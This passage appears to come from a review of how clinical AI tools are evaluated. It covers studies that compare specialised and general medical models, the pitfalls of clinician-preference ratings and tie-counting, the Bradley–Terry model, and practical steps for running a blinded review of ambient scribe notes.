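The results of a later preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), favoured OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of three general models, mostly on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. According to Spichak, none of the authors are affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and run the data collection and paid the physicians. The two studies took their questions from users of different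 products. People learn what a tool is good at and ask it those things, so each sample may have suited the kind of system it came from.

### Why the results differ

In these studies, "specialised" refers to different kinds of product. Rad AI and John Snow Labs trained the model further, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI search medical sources and write an answer from what they find. A good result for one approach is therefore weak evidence about the other.

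The task probably matters too. Writing an impression or a summary means rearranging facts the model already has, and a specialised model can learn how a specialty selects and orders them. Answering an open question requires broad knowledge, which large general models have. This fits the results of Kocaman and colleagues, whose small model led clearly on summaries but not on the relevance of its answers to open questions.

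Length can help or hurt the same model, depending on the task. GPT-4.1 lost radiologists' votes because of its extra detail, but extra detail in an answer to a clinical question can raise a model's scores for completeness and safety. Neither study matched the length of the texts, so neither shows how the models would compare if their texts were equally short.

Many of the specialised models' wins were against general models that their makers have since replaced. In *GastroGPT*, a blinded panel gave a model built for gastroenterology 8.1 out of 10, against 5.2 for GPT-4 and 7.0 for an early Claude. The specialised model won on six of seven tasks, all but follow-up planning. Vishwanath and colleagues used newer general models, from early 2026. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did not beat several general ones, but warned that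 this does not show that medical training is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation and scale.

Exam questions no longer distinguish medical models from general ones. TechTarget reports that a new OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, while three general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, with the lowest-scoring one missing about six questions.

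Local style may explain much of the radiology result. The radiologists who had written the reports slightly preferred their own impressions to Rad AI's, and Rad AI's system had learned to imitate them. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* reports that its model's ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with radiologists' wording, fell from 46.5 to 40.7 for CT and from 51.0 to 24.6 for MRI when the model moved from one San Francisco hospital to another. A drop would be expected if the model had learned the first hospital's style, though the patients may also have differed.

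No study in this group varied these factors one at a time. To isolate the effect of medical training, an evaluator would compare a medical model with the general model it was built on, giving both the same length limit and the same examples of local text. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* comes closest, because its medical model, MedGemma, has a general counterpart of the same size. It found that medical models did well for their size, especially on images, though larger models often did better overall.

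To test a specialised product, a hospital can give a current general model a few dozen of its own de-identified reports as examples, set a length limit and include the model's output in the blinded comparison. If clinicians like that output as much as the specialised product's, the product's advantage was mostly style.

### A signal inside the model

All the methods so far rate the finished text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also looked for signs of specialty knowledge in the model's internal activity while it writes. They sorted 8,617 hospital discharge summaries into 17 disease categories by billing code and ran them through language models. For each category, they compared the average internal activity on its notes with the average on all other notes. The difference gave them a pattern, which they call a concept center, that marks the category.

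They then measured how strongly the musculoskeletal pattern appeared in each of Qwen's answers to the questions about bones, joints and muscles:

> strength = average over all tokens of (activity for the musculoskeletal pattern − average activity for all 17 patterns)

Before anyone rated the answers, the researchers predicted that clinicians would prefer the answer with the higher strength in each pair. Some answers came from a third version of the prompt, which told the model to act as a specialist in an unrelated field.

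The two raters judged 38 cases and expressed a preference 194 times. The prediction was right in 55.7% of these judgements, which is not significantly better than chance. It was right in 76% (38 of 50) of the quarter with the largest differences in strength and in 49% (70 of 144) of the rest, which is about chance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not mention splitting the results by the size of the difference when they describe their analysis plan, and both raters judged the same pairs, so the 50 judgements are not independent. The 76% needs confirmation with more raters and cases.

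The signal may mostly detect answers that stray from the topic. It did best, with 64% of judgements correct, when one answer came from the plain prompt and the other from the unrelated specialist, who brought blood diseases into a question about a knee replacement. It was right in only 48% of judgements between the plain answer and the matching specialist's, both of which should be on topic. Measuring the signal also requires access to the model's internal activity, which the makers of commercial scribes do not normally give to hospitals.

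## Measuring clinician preference

Several of the comparisons between specialised and general models were decided by which text clinicians preferred. Preferences take less work to collect than error counts, because nobody has to list the needed facts or agree on what an error is. But the result depends on how evaluators ask the question, how they count ties and who chooses.

### Ways to ask

| Format | Question about Mr Hale's notes | Main weakness |
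|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which note is better? | Raters must pick one even if they see no difference |
| Choice with ties | Is one better, are they equal, or is neither any good? | The result depends on how evaluators count the ties |
| Ranking | Put these three notes in order | The order does not show how big the gaps are |
| Separate ratings | How useful is this note, from 1 to 5? | Strict and lenient raters use the scale differently |
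| Acceptability | Would you sign this note as it stands? | Two notes that both pass look the same |

A rater's strictness does not affect which of two texts they choose, because it applies to both. In the scribe study by Palm and colleagues, one of the two cardiology reviewers gave consistently lower scores than the other reviewers. This makes average scores in cardiology hard to compare with those in other specialties, but it does not affect that reviewer's choices between notes.

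Reviewers' ratings on separate criteria can also differ from their overall preference. In that study, reviewers scored the physicians' notes slightly higher on average (4.25 out of 5, against 4.20 for the AI notes) but chose the AI note more often (47% against 39%). The average gives every criterion the same weight, but reviewers making an overall choice may have cared more about the AI notes' thoroughness than about their length.

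Pairwise choices and rankings are relative, so a dangerous draft can rank first if the others are worse. A cardiologist who has read the transcript of Mr Hale's visit might prefer draft B to draft A but should sign neither, since one has the wrong dose and the other omits the allergy. Asking reviewers whether each draft is acceptable would reveal this. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, which covers X-rays in the emergency department, therefore measures clinical acceptability separately from diagnostic performance.

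### How the stated use changes the answer

Experts compared chest X-ray reports by MedGemma, the medical model described in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, with the original radiologists' reports. They rated MedGemma's report as equal or better for 68% of normal X-rays and 49% of abnormal ones, but judged that 81% of its reports would probably lead to the same or better clinical decisions. This last figure can be higher than both ratings because a report that is worse than the original can still lead to the same treatment.

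A stricter question can have the opposite effect, revealing a difference that total scores miss. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' and the model's summaries. The clinicians also said whether they trusted each summary, and 95.5% of the physicians' summaries were trusted by both of their reviewers, compared with 85.3% of the model's.

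Evaluators should tell raters how the note will be used when asking which one they prefer. For example, they could ask, "You are seeing Mr Hale next week and have one minute to prepare. Which note would you rather have?" If they ask only "Which note is better?", each rater has to imagine a reader. Evaluators should also specify whether the clinician may edit the text first, because a note with one missing line may be unfit to sign but a good starting point.

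### Win rates and ties

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a system wins. If raters can call a tie, evaluators have to decide how to count it. Football statisticians have the same problem with draws, and *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (2024) lists the usual shortcuts: counting a draw as a win for both teams, half a win for each or a win for neither, or picking a winner at random. Evaluators can also leave ties out.

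The choice matters most when ties are common, as they were in an influential early study, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023). Ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by medical experts, judging which was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information. They rated GPT-4's summary better in 36% of these judgements and the expert's in 19%, and the other 45% were ties. The table compares this result with that of Palm and colleagues, where about 14% of judgements were ties.

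| How ties count | AI notes in Palm and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries in Van Veen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As losses | 47% | 36% |
| As half a win | 54% | 59% |
| Left out | 55% | 65% |
| As wins ("at least as good") | 61% | 81% |

The AI text in the first study has the higher win rate if ties count as losses, but the lower one under every other rule. A vendor could truthfully advertise the second result as "81% equivalent or better", and a critic could truthfully say that physicians preferred the model in only 36% of judgements. Reports should give the numbers of wins, losses and ties so that readers can apply their own rule. They should also count "both good" and "both bad" separately, because only "both good" is a reason to buy either product.

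### The Bradley–Terry model

Win rates can mislead when systems face different opponents. Suppose clinicians compare scribes X and Y on 50 consultations and choose X 30 times. They then compare Y with a third scribe, Z, on 100 consultations and choose Y 80 times, but they never compare X with Z.

| Scribe | Wins | Comparisons | Win rate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 50 | 60% | 6 |
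| Y | 20 + 80 = 100 | 150 | 67% | 4 |
| Z | 20 | 100 | 20% | 1 |

Y has the highest win rate even though it lost to X, because two-thirds of its comparisons were against the weak scribe Z. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a strength s:

> chance that X beats Y = s(X) / [s(X) + s(Y)]

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so Z's strength can be set at 1. Y beat Z 80 times to 20, a ratio of four to one, which gives Y a strength of 4. X beat Y 30 times to 20, so X's strength is 1.5 times Y's, or 6. The model ranks X first and predicts that X would beat Z in 6 / (6 + 1) = 86% of comparisons, even though no clinician compared the two. When clinicians have compared every pair, the ratios are rarely this consistent, so software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

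Published scores are usually logarithms of the strengths. If θ is the natural logarithm of s, the same formula becomes:

> chance that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + e^−[θ(X) − θ(Y)])

The basic model has no place for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that chatbot rankings have handled them as half a win for each side. An extension set out in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) treats a tie as a third outcome. In terms of strengths, the chances of a win for X, a win for Y and a tie are in the ratio:

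> s(X) : s(Y) : ν√[s(X) × s(Y)]

Ties become more likely as ν rises and as the two strengths get closer. In the study by Palm and colleagues, the AI notes had 89 wins, 74 losses and 26 ties, so the ratio of the strengths is 89 to 74, or 1.2, and ν is 26 / √(89 × 74), or 0.32.

All of these versions use one scale for all raters. In the CT study described earlier, radiologists rejected GPT-4.1's impressions while oncologists had no significant preference, so a single score for both groups would not accurately describe either group's preference. Evaluators who expect groups to differ like this should fit the model separately for each group.

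### What clinicians say they are choosing

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the Bradley–Terry model to rank answers to clinicians' own questions. On the MedArena website, a clinician types a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and picks one, a tie or neither. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences covering 12 models. Only about a third of the questions asked for the kind of medical facts or evidence that exams test. Many of the others concerned treatment, a particular case or how to explain something to a patient.

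Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first in the main table with a rating of 1,128, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 1,103, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Only two of the ten models in the table won more than half their comparisons, probably because the published win rates don't count ties or "neither" as wins. The companies have since released much newer models, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

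Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the preferences, just under 10%. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Accuracy was the second most common reason according to the paper's results section, but its abstract reports that clinicians cited clarity more often. Clinicians may still have considered accuracy important, since it is not a reason to prefer one answer when both look correct.

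The reasons varied with the task. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for questions about documentation, while presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons for communication with patients. These percentages come from small subsets of the 153 reasons, and a language model sorted the reasons.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether formatting had decided the ranking. They added differences in length, headings, lists, bold text and citations to the Bradley–Terry model so that these would not count toward a system's rating. Bold text made an answer more likely to be preferred, while lists made it less likely. The preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804), but length had no significant effect after adjusting for the other factors. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.96, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost first place.

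The ranking therefore does not depend much on formatting. But these controls adjust for features such as length and bold text, not for a confident tone or a well-organised argument, so they cannot show whether clinicians chose the more accurate answers. Clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to judge a pair, which is enough time to read two answers quickly but not to look up a dose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may favour answers that are wrong but persuasive.

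### Agreeing on the better answer but not on its errors

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, asked the same raters about both preference and errors. Three doctors, with one, four and 23 years of experience, compared answers from ChatGPT 3.5 with those from the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany, using 70 questions that clinicians had sent to the centre in 2023. For each pair, the doctors said which answer was better and whether either contained false information.

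| Rater's experience | Preferred the centre's answer | Found an error in the centre's answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943 for preference but 0.486 for errors. The published counts imply that two raters agreed about 97% of the time on whether an answer was the better one, and about 80% of the time on whether it contained an error. According to their comments, some raters had counted missing information as an error, so differing definitions may partly explain the lower agreement on errors. The most experienced rater found the most errors, which suggests that the others missed some.

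The close agreement on preference doesn't show that preference is generally the more reliable measure, because ChatGPT's answers were so much worse that most raters would have agreed. One answer described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. The raters also recognised nearly every ChatGPT answer, so they may partly have been agreeing about which source they trusted. All three raters co-wrote the paper. ChatGPT 3.5 was already old when the study appeared, and raters would probably agree much less if they compared two good current systems.

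The study shows that reviewers' agreement on the better text is only weak evidence that they agree on errors. If a panel reports that its members nearly always chose the same text, a hospital still doesn't know whether they would find the same mistakes in it.

### When clinicians prefer the text with more errors

In the Hannover study, the preferred answers also had fewer errors. But Palm and colleagues' reviewers chose the AI notes more often even though they also flagged hallucinations in them more often.

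*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by physicians and by a language model for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians rated both kinds without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Model's summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
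| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The difference in overall quality was not significant, and the paper concludes that reviewers preferred the two kinds of summary equally. A hospital that had asked only about quality and preference would have missed that the model's summaries contained 60% more errors. Individual errors were about equally harmful in both kinds, so the model's summaries were riskier mainly because they contained more errors.

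The claim of equal preference is weaker than it looks. Reviewers chose the physician's summary 195 times and the model's 143 times, and had no preference 62 times. Excluding ties, they chose the physician's summary 58% of the time. The test behind the claim (a chi-squared value of 5.2, with P = 0.27) matches a comparison of these answers between hospital physicians, primary care physicians and physicians in nursing facilities. That comparison shows no clear difference between the groups, but it does not test whether the summaries were equally popular. Although the judgements are not independent, because several reviewers judged each pair, reviewers seem to have modestly preferred the physicians' summaries.

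The hospital physicians, who had checked both summaries against the patient's notes, chose the physician's version 104 times and the model's 64 times. The nursing facility physicians, who had not checked the notes, split 52 to 51. Checking the notes may have led the hospital physicians to give errors more weight, but the difference between the groups could also be chance.

An earlier study of X-ray reports, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision-language models in radiology report generation* (2024), found a similar gap between preference and accuracy. A panel of radiologists compared reports by the AI system Flamingo-CXR with clinicians' reports. At least half of the panel rated the AI report as preferable or equivalent in 56.1% of intensive care cases and 77.7% of other cases. This rule favours the AI because it counts ties as successes and requires only half the panel to agree. Outside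 intensive care, 47.6% of the AI reports contained a clinically significant error, compared with 38.8% of the clinicians' reports. Newer systems have overtaken Flamingo-CXR, but the same rule would still hide a gap in error rates like this one.

The largest test of whether preference tracks safety is from August 2026. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded choices between models' answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries made the choices and rated the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A score of −1 or lower counted as a failure. Four of the models that did not take part in the image-based tests show how little the two measures had in common:

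| Model | Bradley–Terry score | Failures on harmlessness | Failures on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |

By the formula above, GPT-OSS would beat Llama 3.3 in 79% of comparisons, yet GPT-OSS's answers failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. Across the 12 models in the paper's table, the correlation between preference scores and harmlessness failures is only about −0.06. The paper reports −0.61 for this relationship, which doesn't match the data in its table.

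The models did not all answer the same questions, so a model with a high failure rate may have had harder cases. Elhassan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two answers to the same question. They report that in a substantial share of choices, the preferred answer scored no higher on safety than the rejected one. They also found that "surface" features explained slightly more of the variation in preferences than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. But these features include clinicians' ratings of completeness as well as clarity and length. An answer that leaves out a warning is incomplete in a way that affects safety, so the result does not show that clinicians chose on style alone.

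### Who is choosing

Preferences can differ between specialties, and even more between individual raters. Both of Palm and colleagues' reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology favoured the physician's notes, one of them by 88% to 6%. One cardiology reviewer favoured the AI notes by 70% to 15%. A single physician wrote all of the comparison notes in each specialty, so the difference between specialties may come from the gynaecologist writing better notes than the cardiologist rather than from what reviewers in each specialty want from a note.

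Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, examined whether physicians' preferences differed by region and experience. In spring 2025, 52 physicians ranked three anonymous answers to each of several patients' questions from Reddit, one written by a verified physician on Reddit and the others by GPT-4 and Meta AI. GPT-4's answers had the best mean rank (1.63), followed by Meta AI's (1.83) and the Reddit physicians' (2.53).

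A mean rank is one plus the average number of rivals ranked higher, so it can be checked against the win rates. GPT-4 ranked above the physicians in 118 of 150 rankings and above Meta AI in 86. The physicians therefore ranked above it in 32 rankings and Meta AI in 64, which gives GPT-4 a mean rank of 1 + (32 + 64)/150 = 1.64. The same arithmetic implies that Meta AI ranked above the physicians about 74% of the time.

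The physicians' answers came last in every region and at every level of experience, but most of the groups are too small to compare. There were 25 respondents in North America, 13 in Africa and eight in Asia. Meta AI's lead over GPT-4 in Europe is due to one respondent. More than half of the respondents had practised for less than five years, and only nine for more than 15. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against regional differences.

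The comparison also favoured the models because volunteers on a forum often write brief, conversational replies, which are a poor guide to what a physician would send a patient from a clinic. The instructions asked which answer "most appropriately answers the question", and Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have put accuracy first and others clarity. If two regions had differed, it would have been unclear whether their physicians had different preferences or had interpreted the instructions differently.

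### When to rely on preference

Asking clinicians what they prefer is useful because a checklist covers only what its writers thought of. A note can contain every required fact but put the new dose after a page of normal results, and a reply to a patient can be correct but frightening. Clinicians notice such problems without needing a category for them. They can also weigh thoroughness against length for the specific task, which an average of separate scores cannot do.

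The argument against relying on clinician preference is that a clinician can only weigh the faults she notices, and without the transcript she cannot tell that draft B omits an allergy. Well-organised text can also make a reader less inclined to check it.

Which argument applies depends largely on whether raters have time to find the relevant faults. Van Veen and colleagues used short sources and summaries, and excluded doctor-patient conversations because they were too long for the readers. Their physicians could compare each summary with its source, and the summaries they preferred were also more accurate, with invented information in 5% of GPT-4's summaries and 12% of the experts'. When a discharge summary draws on hundreds of record entries, a rater's preference mostly reflects how the text reads unless the rater has checked the record first.

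Clinician preference is good evidence for choosing between texts that have already passed an error check, such as two layouts of the same note or a long and a short version of a letter. It is also good evidence about tone and order if the raters are the people who will use the text. It is poor evidence that a text is accurate or complete, and a tie in preference is poor evidence that two products are equally safe. How much clinicians edit a draft in daily use is also poor evidence of accuracy, completeness or safety, since they do not correct errors they have missed.

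Elhassan and colleagues propose combining the two measures. They reverse a clinician's choice if the clinician scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. This gives safety more weight in the ranking, but a one-point difference in accuracy then overrides every other reason for a choice, and readers can no longer see which answers clinicians preferred.

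A simpler method is to report how many wins remain after excluding those where the preferred note contains a critical error. Suppose clinicians prefer scribe X's note in 55 of 100 comparisons and scribe Y's in the other 45. Reviewers then check the winning notes against the transcripts and find a critical error in 15 of X's and three of Y's. That leaves X with 40 wins and Y with 42. The evaluators should publish the counts from before and after the check, so that readers can see which scribe clinicians preferred and how often the preferred note contained a dangerous error.

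With a small panel, evaluators can also ask each question twice, first when raters have seen only the notes and again after they have read the transcript. If few raters change their minds, the first answers were probably a fair guide, but a cardiologist's preference for draft B was not if she drops it as soon as she reads about the penicillin.

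## Setting up a blinded clinician review

A panel's ratings depend heavily on decisions evaluators make before anyone reads a note. Suppose Mr Hale's heart failure clinic is considering an ambient scribe and wants to run its own blinded review. The order of the steps matters because a vague question or badly chosen cases are hard to fix once the ratings are in.

### The question and the pass mark

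A review question needs a comparison and a threshold, and "Is the scribe any good?" has neither. The clinic could instead ask, "Do the scribe's unedited drafts contain a critical error more often than our cardiologists' own notes of the same visits?" McKinney and colleagues list three possible aims: showing that a product meets a minimum standard, comparing products with each other, and comparing a product with clinicians. The threshold depends on the aim, so for a comparison with its cardiologists, the clinic might require the review to rule out a critical error rate more than five percentage points above theirs.

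The team should write down the pass mark before it sees any ratings. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever measure favours the product. If a review has nine independent rating scales and the texts are equally good on all of them, the chance that at least one scale shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

### Choosing the cases

With consecutive selection, the clinic includes every eligible visit from a set date until it has enough. McKinney and colleagues recommend this because it includes the unclear cases that people leave out when choosing by hand. But if one visit in 20 uses an interpreter, 100 consecutive visits will include only about five with an interpreter.

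With stratified selection, the clinic takes a fixed number of visits from each group, such as 50 with an interpreter and 50 without. It then has to weight the results by each group's share of its usual visits. If 30% of the interpreter notes and 10% of the others contain a critical error, the plain average is 20%. But if only 5% of the clinic's visits use an interpreter, the rate for the clinic as a whole is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10%, or 11%.

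Simulated visits with actors can test scribes on hard cases before any patient is involved. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 16 specialists at a Veterans Health Administration simulation centre saw actors in scenarios that included translators and noisy interruptions. Two scribes recorded each conversation at the same time, so both had the same material. Such a test can show that a scribe fails with an interpreter, but not how often it will fail in a real clinic.

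The sample of cases becomes biased when a vendor supplies them, or when doctors switch off the recording for difficult visits. Published case reports are also a poor choice because the model may have been trained on them. For a discharge summary, the team must remove anything written after the patient left, or the model will have information that the original doctor lacked.

### Freezing the system

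Vendors update scribes without announcing it, so the clinic should get the version in writing from the vendor, produce all the drafts within a few days and save each one with its date, template and settings. McKinney and colleagues advise starting a fresh session for every case so that earlier cases cannot influence later notes.

The scribe can produce a different note each time it runs on the same recording. The plan should require the panel to rate the first draft, because otherwise someone may run the scribe three times and submit the best result. A few repeat runs will show how much the drafts vary. If the team changes the prompt or template after reading the test notes, those notes become practice material, and the team needs new cases for the test.

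### Choosing comparators

The choice of comparison notes can affect how well an AI scribe is rated. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 AI notes with clinicians' own notes from the same outpatient appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. In a 2026 study by the Veterans Health Administration, clinicians wrote notes from recordings specifically for the study, and their notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The comparison notes may not explain the reversal, because the scribes, visits and rating forms also differed. But clinicians probably take more care over notes written for a study than over notes written during a busy clinic.

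The fairest comparison for the clinic is the note its own cardiologists would otherwise write on an ordinary day. The one disadvantage of these notes is that they may include findings the cardiologist didn't say aloud. A rater who has only the recording should mark such a finding "cannot tell" and not count it as an invention.

The clinic could also include drafts that a cardiologist has corrected, since these would enter the record. Taylor Anderson, who led the study of five digital scribes described earlier, told the magazine Federal Practitioner that nobody had yet studied the edited notes.

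### Hiding the author

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people rated a model's output. Only 41 reported that the raters were blinded, 20 used unblinded raters, and most of the others did not report either way.

A note's style can reveal its author even after names are removed. Scribes tend to use the same headings every time and write in full sentences, while doctors abbreviate and make typing errors. A stock phrase such as "The patient verbalised understanding" can identify a product after a few notes. For *The Cydoc smart patient intake form accelerates medical note writing* (2023), researchers put every note into 12-point Times New Roman and removed bold, italics and underlining. This hides differences in formatting, but reviewers can still see differences in wording and length.

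Length is hard to equalise. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 to stay within 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer. The models' answers were still longer on average, at 124 tokens for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama, compared with 106 for the physicians. The researchers also had to drop four of Llama's answers because they hit the limit and stopped mid-sentence.

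Evaluators can use plain formatting for the error check and keep the original layout for the preference question, since layout is part of what clinicians are choosing. This is better than asking someone to rewrite all the texts in one style, because the rewriter might correct an error or add one, and the panel would no longer be rating the product.

Evaluators can check whether the blinding worked by showing raters each text again after the last rating and asking who wrote it, how sure they are and what they based their guess on. Asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues. Evaluators should report the share of correct guesses separately for each kind of author. If 11 of every 14 notes came from software, a rater who always answered "software" would be right 79% of the time overall, even if they couldn't tell the two kinds of notes apart.

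Correct guesses do not prove that the ratings are biased. A rater who says "the headings are always the same" has noticed a formatting cue that weakens the blinding, while one who says "it describes an examination during a phone call" has noticed an error in the text. If the clinic also asks for guesses in its pilot, it can remove such formatting cues before the main review.

### What a study with and without blinding can isolate

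*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-stage study in which five physicians at an Israeli hospital rated answers to clinical dilemmas. In the first stage, each physician put five dilemmas to GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and OpenEvidence, asked up to ten questions per dilemma, and rated the answers knowing which model had produced them. In the second, each physician submitted five new dilemmas and received four unlabelled answers to each, three that researchers had obtained from the same models and one that a researcher had written without AI. The models' answers received a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

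Other differences between the stages could have hidden an effect of blinding. The physicians questioned the models themselves only in the first stage, and researchers gave the answers a common layout, length and style only in the second. The dilemmas were also different, and every physician did the unblinded stage first. If knowing that software wrote an answer lowered its rating by half a point, and being able to ask follow-up questions raised it by half a point, the two effects would cancel out. With so few physicians, the study could also have missed a modest effect. According to the paper's calculation, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about a quarter to half a point, depending on how much the ratings varied.

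The second stage allows a fair comparison between the human and AI answers, since the same physician rated all four answers to each dilemma. The human answers scored higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not significantly higher overall. None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight items. The physicians knew that exactly one answer in each set was human, which may have encouraged them to look for it. The study reports no check on whether they could identify it.

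To isolate the effect of blinding, evaluators would use one set of texts and decide at random, for each rater and text, whether to show a label naming the author. The average difference between ratings of labelled and unlabelled texts would then be due to the label.

Blinding did not help physicians notice false references in a study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues. The physicians were no less satisfied with o1's answers, even though 65% of the papers it cited did not exist.

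### Order and source

Each rater needs a separate random order, so that tiredness at the end of a session does not always affect the same texts. Showing both notes of a visit together saves reading time, but the rater knows the case by the time she reaches the second note and will find its omissions more easily. The scribe's note should come first for half of the visits. Bologna and colleagues kept all the answers to a question in one batch and shuffled the questions. They also repeated a few texts at the end to see whether raters agreed with their own earlier judgements.

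Raters should have the same source as the writer. For a scribe, that means the recording or an independent transcript, not the scribe's own transcript. If the scribe that confused Cetraben with cetirizine had made the same mistake in its transcript, a rater relying on that transcript would have marked the note as correct.

### Choosing a rating form

The best-known rating form is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which was designed for notes written by clinicians. Raters score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent.

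Many studies change the form but keep its name, so their scores are not comparable. The Veterans study used ten items, the outpatient study used eight, and *Assessment of AI-Generated Pediatric Rehabilitation SOAP-Note Quality* (2025) used five items on a three-point scale. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, the scribe's own users filled in an eight-item version, and their ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5.

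Raters often disagree when they use the PDQI-9. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, seven doctors in training rated 31 AI summaries on eight of the form's items. Two raters gave the same score 62% of the time, but agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.19. Walker and colleagues, cited in *Open-Source Tool for Evaluating Human-Generated vs. AI-Generated Medical Notes* (2025), state in their paper's title that the PDQI-9 "is not useful" for judging scribes' notes in emergency medicine. Agreement was much higher in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports*, at 0.74 for the average of eight items, so the form's reliability depends on the documents and the raters.

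A total score is also a poor measure of safety. Draft B might get 5 on eight items and 3 for thoroughness, a total of 43 out of 45, even though it omits the penicillin allergy. In the outpatient study, the AI notes had a higher total than the clinicians' notes but scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapts the form into PDSQI-9, for AI summaries of several earlier notes. PDSQI-9 drops "up to date" and "internally consistent" as separate items, and adds one item on whether the summary cites the notes it draws on and another on stigmatising language. Its definitions also place more emphasis on invented and missing facts.

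Its developers also trained the raters. Three senior physicians scored three example cases, which they then used in a live training session. The raters practised, asked questions and scored three more cases on their own. The main review began only once they agreed. Seven physicians produced 779 ratings of 200 summaries. The developers calculated that with at least five raters, each had to complete at least 84 evaluations to measure agreement precisely enough. A junior physician took a median of 11 minutes per evaluation, so 84 evaluations would take about 15 hours.

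The reported reliability of 0.867 is high, but it describes scores averaged over several raters. One rater's scores would be less reliable. The developers also told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries, including all 100 from the two weaker models, and raters agree more easily when some texts are obviously bad. A clinic that compares two good scribes should expect less agreement, even with the same form and training.

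### Rating whole texts or single sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested whether raters should judge an answer as a whole or sentence by sentence. Six physicians rated answers to 100 patients' questions both ways, with three physicians rating each answer. In the sentence version, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer.

| Measure | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
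| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Agreement on whether the answer explains risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| Correctness score, physicians' answers | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Correctness score, GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Correctness score, Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Average time per answer | 4.0 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

The physicians' answers ranked last for correctness when raters judged whole answers, but first when they judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked the physicians down for being brief. Raters also agreed more when judging sentences, which may be partly due to the agreement formula. It assumes that raters who guess would use every label equally often, so raters get a high score when they agree that nearly every sentence is correct.

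Relevance is harder to judge from one sentence because it depends on the rest of the answer. Neither method worked well for risks, probably because raters had to notice missing facts without a list of what the answer needed.

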